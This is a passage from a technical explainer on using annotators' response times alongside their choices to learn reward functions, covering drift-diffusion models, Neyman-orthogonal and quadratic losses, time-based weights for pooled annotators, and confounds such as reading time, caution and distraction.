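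### The orthogonal loss

Their solution adds a correction term:

$$\big(Y - (T - t(X))\,\tilde r(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2$$

The new quantity $\tilde r(X)$ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, which can come from an ordinary choice-only reward model. The term $T - t(X)$ is the time a person took minus the time predicted for that pair. If the predictions are right, these differences average to zero and the correction has no effect on average. If the predictions are too high by some amount, the differences average to minus that amount. Multiplying by $\tilde r(X)$ converts this error in time into the error it would have caused in the choice, and subtracting the result removes most of that error.

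How much damage remains follows from a little algebra. Write $r_0$ and $t_0$ for the true reward difference and the true mean time. With unlimited data on a pair, the naive loss gives an estimate of $r_0 t_0/t$. The orthogonal loss gives an estimate whose error is

$$\frac{(t_0 - t)(r_0 - \tilde r)}{t}$$

This is the product of two errors, one in the predicted time and one in the rough reward. If either is zero, the final estimate is exactly right. If both are small, their product is much smaller. Suppose the true reward difference is 2:

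| Errors in the first stage | Naive estimate | Orthogonal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time 20% too high, rough reward 20% too low | 1.67 | 1.93 |
| Time 10% too high, rough reward 10% too low | 1.82 | 1.98 |

Halving the first-stage errors roughly halves the error of the naive estimate but cuts the error of the orthogonal estimate to about a quarter, because errors in the estimated time affect the orthogonal estimate only to second order. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

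Developers first fit the rough reward model to the choices and a second model to the response times, then hold both fixed while they minimise the orthogonal loss. Instead of fitting the second model, they can calculate the predicted time from the rough reward, using the drift-diffusion formula for the mean response time. Ideally the two stages use different comparisons, so that a chance pattern in the data can't affect both.

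The first stage can be quite imprecise. For linear reward functions, the usual statistical guarantees hold as long as both first-stage errors shrink faster than n^(-1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. With 16 times as much data, these errors must fall to slightly less than half their original size, while the error of the final estimate falls to a quarter.

Sawarni and colleagues also argue that a mistake about the non-decision time matters only to second order. That doesn't follow if the mistake is in the recorded times, because the orthogonal loss protects against poor predictions of the decision time but not against faulty measurements of it. If a developer forgets to subtract the non-decision time, the recorded times and the predictions trained on them are too long by the same amount. The difference $T - t(X)$ stays the same, so the correction doesn't remove the error, and the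 estimate is as far off as with the naive loss.

### Exponential and polynomial error

Learning from choices alone gets harder as preferences get stronger. Sawarni and colleagues show that, for linear reward functions, the variance of the choice-only estimate can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of the orthogonal estimate grows only in proportion to it. If the reward difference for a single pair doubles from 4 to 8, their formulas imply that the choice-only variance rises about 3,000-fold and the orthogonal variance doubles.

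The exponential rate is a worst case. Most datasets contain some closely matched pairs, and a linear model can apply the weights it learns from them to pairs with an obvious winner. A choice-only model should therefore do better in practice than the calculation for a single pair suggests. According to the theory, it still can't do better than the orthogonal estimate, whose variance is no larger at any reward size.

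The guarantee also improves on the one for the regression on ratios. It depends on an average over all pairs, so one very easy pair doesn't loosen the guarantee for the others. It also depends on the total number of comparisons rather than the number of repeated answers to each pair. Sawarni and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks and other non-linear models, but they cap decision times at a large constant. Decision times have no upper limit in the drift-diffusion model, so without the cap a single extreme value could dominate the loss. The cap introduces a small bias that shrinks as the cap rises.

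### What the orthogonal loss achieves in simulations

Sawarni and colleagues compared the orthogonal loss with the naive loss and with ordinary choice-only training in all their experiments. The first experiments used linear reward functions with 5 and 10 features. In these, the error from choice-only training grew rapidly with the size of the rewards, and the orthogonal loss gave the lowest error.

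In another experiment, the true reward function was a randomly generated neural network, and the learner had 2,000 comparisons but didn't know the boundary. In that case, a choice-only model can't supply the rough reward on the right scale, because it estimates the reward multiplied by the boundary rather than the reward divided by the boundary. Sawarni and colleagues therefore replaced the rough reward with a predicted mean choice divided by the predicted time. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated rewards, with the regret in brackets. Regret is the reward lost by following the model's choices instead of always taking the better option.

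| Boundary | Choices only | Naive loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 (0.298) | 10.3 (0.254) | 9.3 (0.254) |
| 1.5 | 18.4 (0.381) | 12.3 (0.315) | 9.8 (0.312) |
| 2.5 | 20.2 (0.376) | 13.2 (0.317) | 10.1 (0.309) |

At the highest boundary, the orthogonal loss gives half the squared error of choice-only training. The naive loss, which also uses response times, reduces regret almost as much as the orthogonal loss does. The orthogonal correction therefore helps most when a system has to estimate how strong a preference is, and much less when it only has to pick the better option.

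The most realistic experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of roughly 500,000 images that AI systems generated from text prompts. The orthogonal loss again had clearly lower error and regret than both alternatives. However, only the prompts and images came from the dataset. The drift-diffusion model simulated both the choices and the response times, using scores from an existing reward model, PickScore, as the "true" rewards.

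None of these experiments uses response times recorded from people. They show that the correction works when its assumptions hold, even for large neural networks and complicated inputs. They don't test whether people looking at two images take longer when they like them equally, or how much of their response time is spent inspecting the images. The experiments also assume that everyone shares one reward function, apart from differences captured by the features. Sawarni and colleagues describe how to combine their loss with DPO but leave doing so to future work.

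### Other models of choices and times

In *Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences* (2024), Shvartsman, Letham and colleagues took a different approach to non-linear rewards and tested it on human data. They used Gaussian processes, flexible statistical models that assume similar options have similar rewards and give a margin of error for every estimate. Fitting such a model requires the likelihood (the probability of the observed answers under each candidate reward function) to be in a form that a computer can easily differentiate, and the drift-diffusion likelihood is not.

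To get round this, they propose either stacking Gaussian processes on top of each other or replacing the drift-diffusion likelihood with an approximation. An earlier version of the work, *Response Time Improves Choice Prediction and Function Estimation for Gaussian Process Models* (Shvartsman, Letham and Keeley, 2023), builds the approximation from standard skewed distributions with three parameters. On three human datasets, the models that used response times estimated the underlying values and predicted held-out choices better than the baselines. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because real answers may not fit the model. However, some of the data came from perception experiments, so the result is not only about preferences.

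Response times can also be modelled without a theory of how people decide. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) links the difference in value between options directly to a standard probability distribution for the response time, such as a Gamma distribution. In this model, choices between options of similar value still take longer, but there is no boundary or accumulating evidence.

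*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to systems that adapt to a new kind of user from examples in the prompt, without further training. It proves that when the user's reward function is new to the system, examples containing only choices are not always enough. Adding response times solves the problem, because the ratio of choice to time is linear in the reward function's unknown weights. The proof assumes that each kind of user includes several annotators with the same reward function.

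### A simpler loss, tested on recorded times

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, found a way to handle pairs seen only once without predicting the decision time at all. In the notation used above, they minimise the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,r(X)^2 - Y\,r(X)$$

For any one pair, the average of this loss is half the mean time multiplied by $r^2$, minus the mean choice multiplied by $r$. This parabola in $r$ has its minimum at the mean choice divided by the mean time. The loss uses each recorded time directly, so there is no need to divide by a single time or train a model to predict it.

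The loss also has a deeper justification. Sawarni and colleagues were put off the likelihood of the response times because it has no simple closed form. Echenique and colleagues show that the joint probability density of a choice and a time is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\,a Y v - v^2 T/2}\,\varphi(T)$$

where $v$ is the drift. The complicated part, $\varphi(T)$, is an infinite sum, but it doesn't contain the drift, so it makes no difference to which reward function fits best. What remains is their quadratic loss, apart from a constant factor. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which makes the best possible use of large samples when the model is correct. For linear reward functions, the orthogonal loss can at most equal this precision, and it requires two extra models. Neither team compared the two losses on the same data.

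The simpler loss still works if people start out leaning towards one option, provided the leanings vary at random and average zero. The ratio of mean choice to mean time then stays the same, although the exact likelihood becomes intractable.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on recorded response times from 100 people, who had each made about 141 choices between some money immediately and $10 after a delay. For each person, the researchers fitted a linear model to the first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The model trained on choices and response times got 6.27% of predictions wrong, compared with 7.54% for the same model trained on choices alone. This is a drop from about 3 mistakes per person to 2.5. A rival model, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately until one option reaches a threshold, got 12.15% wrong.

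The improvement is small, but it was found in data from real people, and a choice-only model is hard to beat when it has 100 answers from one person and only two features to weigh. Adding response times also changed the conclusions about the participants, raising the estimated patience of nearly 90% of them.

People's response times varied less than the fitted drift-diffusion model predicted. About 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which Echenique and colleagues count as a success, but only about 75% to 83% would fall there if the model were correct. The mismatch may arise because the fitted model has no separate non-decision time, a constant delay that lengthens the average response without making response times more variable.

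## What can response times reveal that choices alone cannot?

So far, response times have mainly reduced the number of choices needed to learn preferences. If the drift-diffusion model holds, a developer with enough choices from one person could rank that person's options without response times. But even with unlimited choice data, a researcher can't tell which option a person prefers on average without assuming something about the noise in the choices. Nor can the researcher tell what a pool of anonymous annotators prefers on average if some annotators care much more than others.

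### Why choices need an assumption about noise

People often choose differently when they face the same question twice. Economists describe this with a random utility model, in which A's reward minus B's varies randomly around a long-run average and the person picks A whenever the difference is positive. Researchers want to know the average, but the share of A choices only shows how often the difference is positive. Someone who leans slightly towards A on 60 occasions out of 100 and strongly towards B on the other 40 will choose A more often, even though the average could favour B.

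Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, give an example in which such lopsided noise arises naturally. A person whose attitude to risk varies from day to day chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of winning 20. They take the sure payment 60% of the time. But the lottery looks far better to them on their adventurous days and only moderately worse on their cautious days, so its average utility is about 0.05 higher. A researcher who assumes symmetric noise, as the Bradley–Terry model does, will conclude that this person prefers the sure payment.

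More choices wouldn't expose the mistake. With suitable noise, any split between A and B is compatible with a preference for either.

### Counting choices at every deadline

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace the assumption about noise with the assumption that a person answers faster the further the reward difference is from zero on a given occasion. The researcher doesn't need to know how much faster, but the relationship between the size of the difference and response time must be the same whichever option the person favours.

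Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to A, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the fractions of A choices and B choices that the person makes within time $t$. The person prefers A on average (or is at worst indifferent) if

$$p\,F_A(t) \ge (1-p)\,F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In words, A must be level or ahead at every deadline. Here are two invented people who each answer the same question 100 times and pick A 60 times:

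| Answers given within | Anne: A / B | Bob: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 / 10 | 5 / 25 |
| 2 seconds | 45 / 25 | 30 / 35 |
| any time | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

If A also leads at every deadline in between, Anne prefers A. Bob could prefer either option, because he mostly chooses B when he answers quickly, and those quick answers may reflect strong leanings that outweigh his more frequent choices of A.

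The proof is short. Write $D$ for the random reward difference. Its average is

$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(D > k) - P(D < -k)\big]\,dk$$

Each deadline corresponds to some strength $k$, because the answers given by that deadline are those with a difference larger than $k$ in either direction. If A is never behind, the bracket is never negative, so the average is never negative either.

In the lottery example, the fastest fifth of the answers are all for the lottery, but the sure payment leads overall. Neither option leads at every deadline, so a researcher using this condition would draw no conclusion, which is better than drawing the wrong one. However, this caution leaves some real preferences unresolved.

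Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the preferred option always meets the condition under the usual models, including those with symmetric noise and drift-diffusion models with a constant or falling boundary. With a constant boundary, this is because choice and response time are independent for a given pair, so the option chosen more often overall is also chosen more often by any deadline. The result still holds if the recorded times contain random errors, as long as the errors are unrelated to the strength of the preference.

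If researchers assume symmetric noise, they can use response times to rank two options that a person has never compared. Suppose someone picks C over A 75% of the time and C over B 60% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the right measure to compare is the $(1-p)/p$ percentile of response times for choices of C, rather than the average response time, where $p$ is the share of choices that go to C. For C against A, this is the time by which the person has made a third of their C choices (25/75). For C against B, it is the time by which they have made two thirds of them (40/60). A later time means a weaker preference for C, so if the time for A is later, the person prefers A to B.

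If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, response times give the exact probability of choosing A over B. The journal version of the paper, *Time Will Tell* (2021), reports that these tools give highly accurate predictions.

### Comparing groups of people

Surveys have the same problem. Suppose 70% of rich people and 60% of poor people call themselves "rather happy" and the rest "rather unhappy". The rich could still be less happy on average if the unhappy rich are miserable. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) starts from Bond and Lang's result that answers of this kind can rank two groups only if everyone in one group reports being happy and everyone in the other reports being unhappy, which never happens in real surveys.

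Response times make the requirement much weaker. For each deadline, define a group's surplus as the share that has answered "happy" by then minus the share that has answered "unhappy". Liu and Netzer prove that if this surplus is at least as large among the rich as among the poor at every deadline, the rich are at least as happy on average. The proof assumes that everyone draws the line between "happy" and "unhappy" at the same place and, in its simplest form, that everyone's response speed depends in the same way on how far their happiness is from that line.

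Liu and Netzer also tested whether stronger feelings produce faster answers, in an online survey of nearly 7,500 people. After each question about happiness, trust, risk and similar subjects, a follow-up asked people to refine their answer, for example from "rather happy" to "very happy" or "moderately happy". Those who picked the more extreme version had answered the original question faster on average. The pattern held in all 28 comparisons, 25 of them significant at the 1% level. It also held after controlling for each person's general speed, so it isn't just due to decisive people answering quickly and preferring extreme answers. This is useful evidence for preference learning because the strength of feeling was measured from people's own reports, not from a model fitted to their choices.

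Liu and Netzer could rank the group averages with high confidence in every comparison of attitudes to risk and of satisfaction with work and social life. They often couldn't do so for patience, and the results for overall happiness, trust and politics fell in between.

Liu and Netzer could not rank any groups in a version of the survey with a middle option such as "neither happy nor unhappy". Response times don't help with middle answers, because a slow one could come from someone close to either neighbouring category. They therefore suggest that offering two options and recording response times may be better than using a finer scale. The same argument would count against a "no preference" button in a comparison of chatbot answers.

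People differ in how fast they read and click. Liu and Netzer correct for this by dividing each person's response time by the time they took to state their marital status, a question that doesn't involve strength of conviction. The correction fails if one group pays less attention than another only on hard questions.

### When annotators are pooled and anonymous

Preference datasets usually combine choices from many people, often without recording who made each one. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer answer A, with a drift of +1, and 40% strongly prefer answer B, with a drift of −3. Everyone has a boundary of 1.

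| | Mild supporters of A | Strong supporters of B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Drift | +1 | −3 | −0.6 on average |
| Chance of choosing A | 88% | 0.2% | 53% |
| Mean choice | +0.76 | −0.995 | +0.06 |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mean choice / mean time | +1 | −3 | +0.10 |

The average drift favours B, but annotators choose A 53% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices would score A higher. Choices alone can't correct this, because annotators would also choose A 53% of the time if they all had a faint preference for A, with a drift of 0.06.

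Dividing the mean choice by the mean time works for one person but also gives the wrong sign here. The pooled ratio is an average of people's drifts, weighted by each person's decision time. Strong supporters of B answer quickly, so each counts less than half as much as a mild supporter of A. With unlimited data on this pair, the regression on ratios, the orthogonal loss and the simpler quadratic loss would all converge to +0.10.

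Yet the response times do contain the missing information. In this pool, 70% of the answers given after 0.2 units of time are for B, while 82% of those given after 1 unit are for A. Neither answer leads at every deadline, so the condition of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues does not settle the question, and a stronger assumption about how response time relates to strength of preference is needed.

### A weight for each choice

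Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, supply that assumption by taking the drift-diffusion model literally. They multiply each choice (+1 or −1) by a weight that depends on its decision time, and average the results over the pool. For a boundary $a$ the weight is

$$w(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{c_k^2}{t}-1\right)e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(-1)^k c_k\, e^{-c_k^2/2t}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)a$$

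The formula looks forbidding, but for fast answers and a boundary of 1 it is almost exactly $1/t - 1$:

| Decision time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| 1 / time, for comparison | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The new weight is always smaller than $1/t$, by just enough to remove the bias that comes from dividing each choice by its own time. For a person with drift $v$, choice and time are independent and the mean choice is $\tanh(av)$, so the weighted choice averages $v$ if the weight averages $v/\tanh(av)$. Echenique and colleagues prove that their formula is the only smooth function of time that gives this average for every drift.

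In the example, the weights average 1.31 for the mild supporters of A and 3.01 for the strong supporters of B. Multiplying each by that group's mean choice gives +1 and −3, and averaging over the pool gives −0.6, the correct average. This requires only one answer per person and no knowledge of which camp each annotator belongs to.

The weight depends on the boundary, which developers don't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers. Over a very short time, noise moves the tally much further than drift does, so the rarity of very fast answers depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. To measure this rarity, they calculate $L(\lambda)$, the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all answers, for a large number $\lambda$ that makes slow answers negligible. The quantity $-\log L(\lambda)/\sqrt{2\lambda}$ approaches the boundary as $\lambda$ grows, but slowly. A combination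 of two values gets there faster:

$$\hat a = \frac{\log L(\lambda) - \log L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

For 10,000 answers, their rule sets $\lambda$ to about 28. Ignoring sampling error, the simple version would then give a boundary of 0.76 in the example, and the combined version would give 0.97. The true value is 1.

Echenique and colleagues run a regression on features to score answers that nobody has compared, as Li and colleagues do, but they use the weighted choices instead of the ratios. With enough data, this gives the average of all the annotators' feature weights.

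### How well the weighting works

Echenique and colleagues first tested the method on simulated annotators. In one set of experiments, a thousand to a million of them compared the same two options. Their drifts varied around a mean of 0.25, and they all had a boundary of 1.25. The error of the choice-only estimate stopped falling as the number of annotators grew, even though that estimate used the true boundary. The error of the weighted estimate kept falling, and it was only moderately larger when the boundary had to be estimated. The results were similar with four features and up to ten million answers.

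However, the distortion in these tests was mild. When the drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, the choice-only estimate would settle at about 0.22 instead of the true average of 0.25. A reversal like the one in the example requires a minority with much stronger preferences than the majority, and the simulations don't show how common that is among real annotators.

The test on human data used choices between money today and $10 later, from the same dataset as the test of the quadratic loss. Echenique and colleagues pooled 13,793 answers from 98 people, drew random samples without the participants' identities, and tried to recover the participants' average preference. They compared only the direction of the two feature weights, for money and for delay, not their size. With up to 5,000 answers, the choice-only estimate levelled off at a cosine similarity of 0.993–0.994 with the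 target, an error of between six and seven degrees. The weighted estimate reached 0.998, an error of just under four degrees.

This is a small gain on an easy problem, and the test has two weaknesses. First, the target is an average of estimates based on each person's choices alone. These estimates grow with a person's boundary, so cautious people count for more than they should. Second, the researchers used raw response times without allowing for non-decision time, although their own appendix shows that even a fixed delay ruins the boundary estimate. In the example above, a delay of 0.3 would raise it from 0.97 to about 4.3. An inflated boundary makes the weight nearly proportional to $1/t$, which may still give roughly the right direction, but the experiment then barely tests the exact formula.

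No test on chatbot answers exists yet, because, as Echenique and colleagues note, the standard datasets don't record response times.

### Adapting to a new kind of user

A developer may also want to avoid averaging and serve each kind of user separately. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that choices are not always enough for this, even with unlimited examples, and presents this as a fundamental limit of choice data. But the proof covers only a very simple, single-layer transformer that averages the examples and applies one fixed linear formula to the result. Average choices are a curved function of the reward weights, so no linear formula can undo the curve for every possible user. Logistic regression could recover one user's weights from unlimited choices if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the pairs are varied enough. Response times therefore remove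 a difficulty specific to learners that need a signal linear in the weights.

Response times may still have a practical benefit. In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the choice-only version correctly predicted 92.5% of choices for familiar kinds of users and 69.4% for a new kind. Adding response times lowered accuracy slightly for familiar kinds, to 90.5%, but raised it to 87.5% for the new kind.

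The researchers also used the data on food gambles from 42 people, treating a few participants as the new kind of user. Response times raised accuracy for these participants from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. If the annotators grouped as one kind of user don't share a reward function, the ratio favours the slow and indifferent among them, as it does in the pool of 60% and 40%.

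### Is one person's drift comparable with another's?

Concluding from an average drift of −0.6 that the pool prefers B requires assuming that a unit of drift stands for the same amount of preference in everyone. Response times can't confirm this assumption, because multiplying someone's drift, boundary and noise by the same number changes none of their choices or response times. If the mild supporters of A actually cared four times as much as their drift suggests, but their thinking were also four times as noisy and their boundary four times as high, they would behave exactly as before, but the true average would be $0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 3 = +1.2$, in favour of A.

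Echenique and colleagues defend the comparison between people using voting theory. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule based on rankings alone can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Later work by d'Aspremont and Gevers traced the problem to the assumption that one person's utility can't be compared with another's. Echenique and colleagues present response time as the missing measure of intensity. Response time does measure how strong a person's preferences are relative to that person's own noise, but putting different people on a common scale requires a further assumption. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues are more explicit that the comparability utilitarians need comes from assuming that preference strength and response speed are linked in the same way for everyone.

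Whitfill and Slocum's unit assumes everyone cares equally overall. Using drift instead allows for some people caring more than others, but assumes everyone is equally noisy. Neither assumption is obviously fairer, and we can't use this kind of behaviour to decide between them.

The assumption that everyone has the same boundary is separate and at least partly testable. Echenique and colleagues note that the usual Bradley–Terry model makes an equivalent assumption. If people's boundaries differ, the estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the pool, because the least cautious people answer fastest. Echenique and colleagues concede that this "is not harmless" but argue that the error is small if boundaries differ little.

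If boundaries differ a lot, the error is large. For example, if a person has a drift of 1 and a boundary of 2 but the weights assume a boundary of 1, that person counts as only about 0.14 in the average instead of 1, because nearly all their answers are slow enough to get almost no weight. If half the annotators are like this and the other half have a drift of −0.5 and a boundary of 1, the true average is +0.25, but the method would estimate about −0.18 even with unlimited data.

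Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as annotators who share a task or an interface. To handle non-decision time, they offer a version of the boundary estimate that uses three values of $\lambda$ and removes any delay that is the same for everyone. They leave delays that differ between people to future work. For long chatbot answers, they propose adding reading difficulty to the regression as a feature. This remedy is doubtful because the feature would push the drift towards one of the two answers, whereas hard reading mostly adds time whichever answer the person prefers.

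A pseudonymous label for each annotator would help more. With many answers from the same person, a developer could estimate that person's boundary and delay instead of assuming they match everyone else's. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh a unit of one annotator's drift against a unit of another's.

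## When does a slow answer not mean a weak preference?

An annotator may answer slowly because the text is long, they read slowly, they are cautious, or the phone rang. All of these affect response time without changing the preference. Developers can correct for some of them, but response times recorded for real chatbot comparisons didn't help the reward model when researchers tried using them.

### Long texts and slow readers

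In laboratory experiments, preference strength typically changes response time by about a second. In the gambling task described earlier, choices that people later reversed took about a second longer than those they repeated. Reading two chatbot answers takes much longer than a second, so ordinary variation in reading time can hide an effect of this size.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. Median times per pair ranged from 108 seconds for one annotator to 418 for another. The fastest annotator probably skimmed, since the 108 seconds covered both reading about 1,000 words and rating them. If reading a pair takes 200 seconds, making the stories 10% longer adds 20 seconds, about twenty times the difference in the gambling task, although preference strength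 may also have a larger effect on decisions as complicated as these.

Reading seems to dominate response time even when the task is more than a choice between two options. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), people picked an option from lists of different lengths or ranked the whole list. Each extra option added about the same amount of time. This linear increase fitted the picking task better than Hick's law, a classic result in which each extra alternative adds less time than the one before. It also fitted the ranking task better than the steeper curve the researchers would have expected if sorting took most of the effort.

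Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text, which is a problem for any estimator that subtracts the same constant from every response. Developers can at least measure length and compare only texts of similar length.

Personal speed matters for short tasks too. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), trained annotators made yes-or-no judgments about conversations, and each annotator's median time fell between 2.6 and 6.5 seconds. If a developer pooled these times, a firm judgment from the slowest annotator could look like hesitation by the fastest.

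People also answer faster with practice. Konovalov and Krajbich excluded one of their experiments from some analyses for this reason. Its questions adapted to each person and moved closer to indifference as the session went on, which should have slowed people down while practice sped them up. Any system that deliberately asks people to choose between options they value almost equally will have the same problem.

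### Caution and deadlines

A cautious person needs more evidence before answering, so their boundary is higher. Here are two invented annotators who each answer the same question many times:

| | Boundary | Drift | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| David | 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 1.93 |

Carla's preference is twice as strong as David's, but David waits for twice as much evidence before choosing, so they choose equally consistently. David takes four times as long on average, because his weaker drift and higher boundary each double the time.

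A developer who assumed that everyone has a boundary of 1 would misread David. Someone with that boundary and no preference takes 1.00 on average. David takes longer, so he would seem even less decided than an indifferent person. His consistent choices contradict this, but a developer with only one answer from him couldn't see that. The boundary may also differ between tasks. The same person might choose quickly between two jokes but carefully between two medical answers.

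Deadlines have the opposite effect, since people can meet them by settling for less evidence. With a boundary of 1, the mean decision time is 1.00 at a drift of 0 and 0.25 at a drift of 4. If a deadline cuts the boundary to 0.5, these times fall to 0.25 and 0.12. The difference in mean time between no preference and a very strong one shrinks from 0.75 to 0.13, so even small errors in the non-decision time could hide it.

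Konovalov and Krajbich analysed experiments with time limits of 3 seconds, 10 seconds or none, and people were slowest near indifference in all of them. Response times can therefore be informative even under a fairly tight limit. But people missed the 3-second limit in 2.6% of trials, which were excluded from the analysis. Most of these were probably close calls, so the deadline removed some of the most informative answers.

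A boundary that falls over time works like a deadline that people set for themselves. They stop deliberating over close choices sooner than a constant boundary predicts, so their response times differ less between weak and very weak preferences. Bhui's finding that a constant boundary mostly overestimated the longest times fits this explanation.

### A head start for one answer

Some people lean towards an answer before they have considered it, perhaps because it is on the left. In the drift-diffusion model, their tally of evidence starts closer to that answer's boundary.

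Suppose an annotator has no preference between two answers, but the tally starts halfway to the boundary for the left one. With a boundary of 1, they pick the left answer 75% of the time, and take 0.58 on average to pick the left answer and 1.25 to pick the right. They choose the left answer more often and faster, just as they would if they preferred it. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives a drift of 0.67, although the true drift is zero.

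Showing each answer on the left in half of the trials makes these errors cancel on average. This won't help if people lean towards one kind of answer, as Konovalov and Krajbich suggest they may. An annotator who habitually picks the longer answer would do so whichever side it appeared on.

### When both options are very good

People tend to choose faster between two options they like a lot than between two mediocre ones, even when the difference in reward is the same. Because the drift depends only on that difference, the model predicts equal response times for both pairs.

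One explanation is that evidence for each option accumulates separately until one option reaches a threshold. Suppose there is no noise, the threshold is 10, and each option gains evidence equal to its value every second. If the values are 5 and 4, the better option reaches the threshold after 2 seconds. If they are 2 and 1, it takes 5 seconds, even though the difference in value is the same.

Higher stakes can also slow people down, as in the earlier example of houses and lunches. It's hard to predict which effect would be stronger for chatbot answers. An annotator might choose quickly between two excellent answers because both are pleasing, or take longer to tell them apart because the question is important.

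### Distraction and carelessness

People who work online can walk away in the middle of a question. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, the median response time was 4.1 seconds, but the longest was over 24 hours. One 24-hour answer among 1,000 would raise the average by 86 seconds. The researchers therefore capped the longest times and used the median across three annotators for each judgment. This handles extreme cases, but nobody can distinguish a 20-second interruption from 20 seconds of thought.

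Careless people answer quickly, so a system that treats speed as strength of preference would give their answers the most weight. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges read pairs of texts by writers who had worked under different conditions, and picked the text that seemed human-written. Overall, they chose one group's texts 54% of the time. The fastest quarter of the answers, given in under 10.6 seconds, were split almost evenly, and slower judges favoured that group more. This is weak evidence because the overall preference was so small, but it is the opposite of what we'd expect if the fastest judges were the most certain.

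### Does a fast choice show what comes naturally?

Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind, but people also choose faster when their preference is stronger. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, therefore argue against concluding, as some have, that whichever choice people make faster must be the intuitive one. They imagine an experimenter who pairs good ales with poor bourbons and finds that people choose ale faster. Pairing good bourbons with poor ales would reverse the result.

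Krajbich and colleagues studied 25 people who each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. The typical selfish choice took 2.82 seconds and the typical generous one 3.10. But generosity was often expensive, and people chose the selfish option 64% of the time. After accounting for preference strength, the researchers found no significant difference in speed.

They then showed how easily an analyst could create such a difference. Forty-one people had each chosen 216 times between $25 now and a larger amount later. Across all the questions, impatient and patient choices took about equally long. When the researchers kept only the 140 questions on which waiting paid relatively badly, impatient choices became significantly faster than patient ones (1.15 seconds against 1.26).

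In both analyses, the estimates of preference strength came from the same people's choices. A third experiment avoided this by changing the payoffs directly. Each of 175 people received 40 units of money and decided how much to contribute to a group of four. The researchers varied how much every member received for each unit contributed:

| Return to each member | Average contribution | Faster half of people | Slower half of people |
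|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster people were more selfish than slower people when contributing paid badly, and more generous when it paid well. The difference in the middle row could be chance. An influential study by Rand, Greene and Nowak had used the middle return, found that faster people contributed more, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive. Rand later offered a different explanation with Evans and Dillon. Their 2015 paper, *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, found that people took longer over intermediate contributions than over very small or very large ones, and argued that inner conflict drives response times.

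These results support the link between speed and preference strength, but they count against inferring anything more from speed. If annotators pick cautious chatbot answers faster than bold ones, that may only reflect how the developer paired the answers. Konovalov and Krajbich also warn that one researcher could interpret a slow answer as careful thought while another interprets it as indifference. Either interpretation can be correct, and an annotator who spends three minutes checking a medical claim and finds it false may end up with a very strong preference.

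### Can anyone test whether the model fits?

Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, worked out what a person's choices and times must look like if the drift-diffusion model is correct, whatever the shape of the boundary. Let $p(t)$ be the share of answers given at time $t$ that go to the preferred option, and let $L(t)$ be the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}$. With drift $v$ and a boundary $b(t)$ that can change over time, the odds formula from earlier becomes

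$$L(t) = 2\,v\,b(t)$$

One more equation is needed to separate $v$ from $b(t)$. As before, the tally's average position when the person answers is $v$ times the mean decision time. It is also the average of $b(t)\,(2p(t)-1)$ over all the answers. Setting these equal and substituting for $b(t)$ gives

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } (2p(t)-1)\,L(t)}{2 \times \text{mean decision time}}}$$

Carla and David both have log odds of 4, so the average in the numerator is 0.964 × 4, or 3.86, for each. Dividing by twice the mean time and taking the square root gives a drift of 2 for Carla and 1 for David. The boundaries are then 1 and 2, which are the correct values. So with enough answers to the same question, choices and response times together can separate caution from preference strength.

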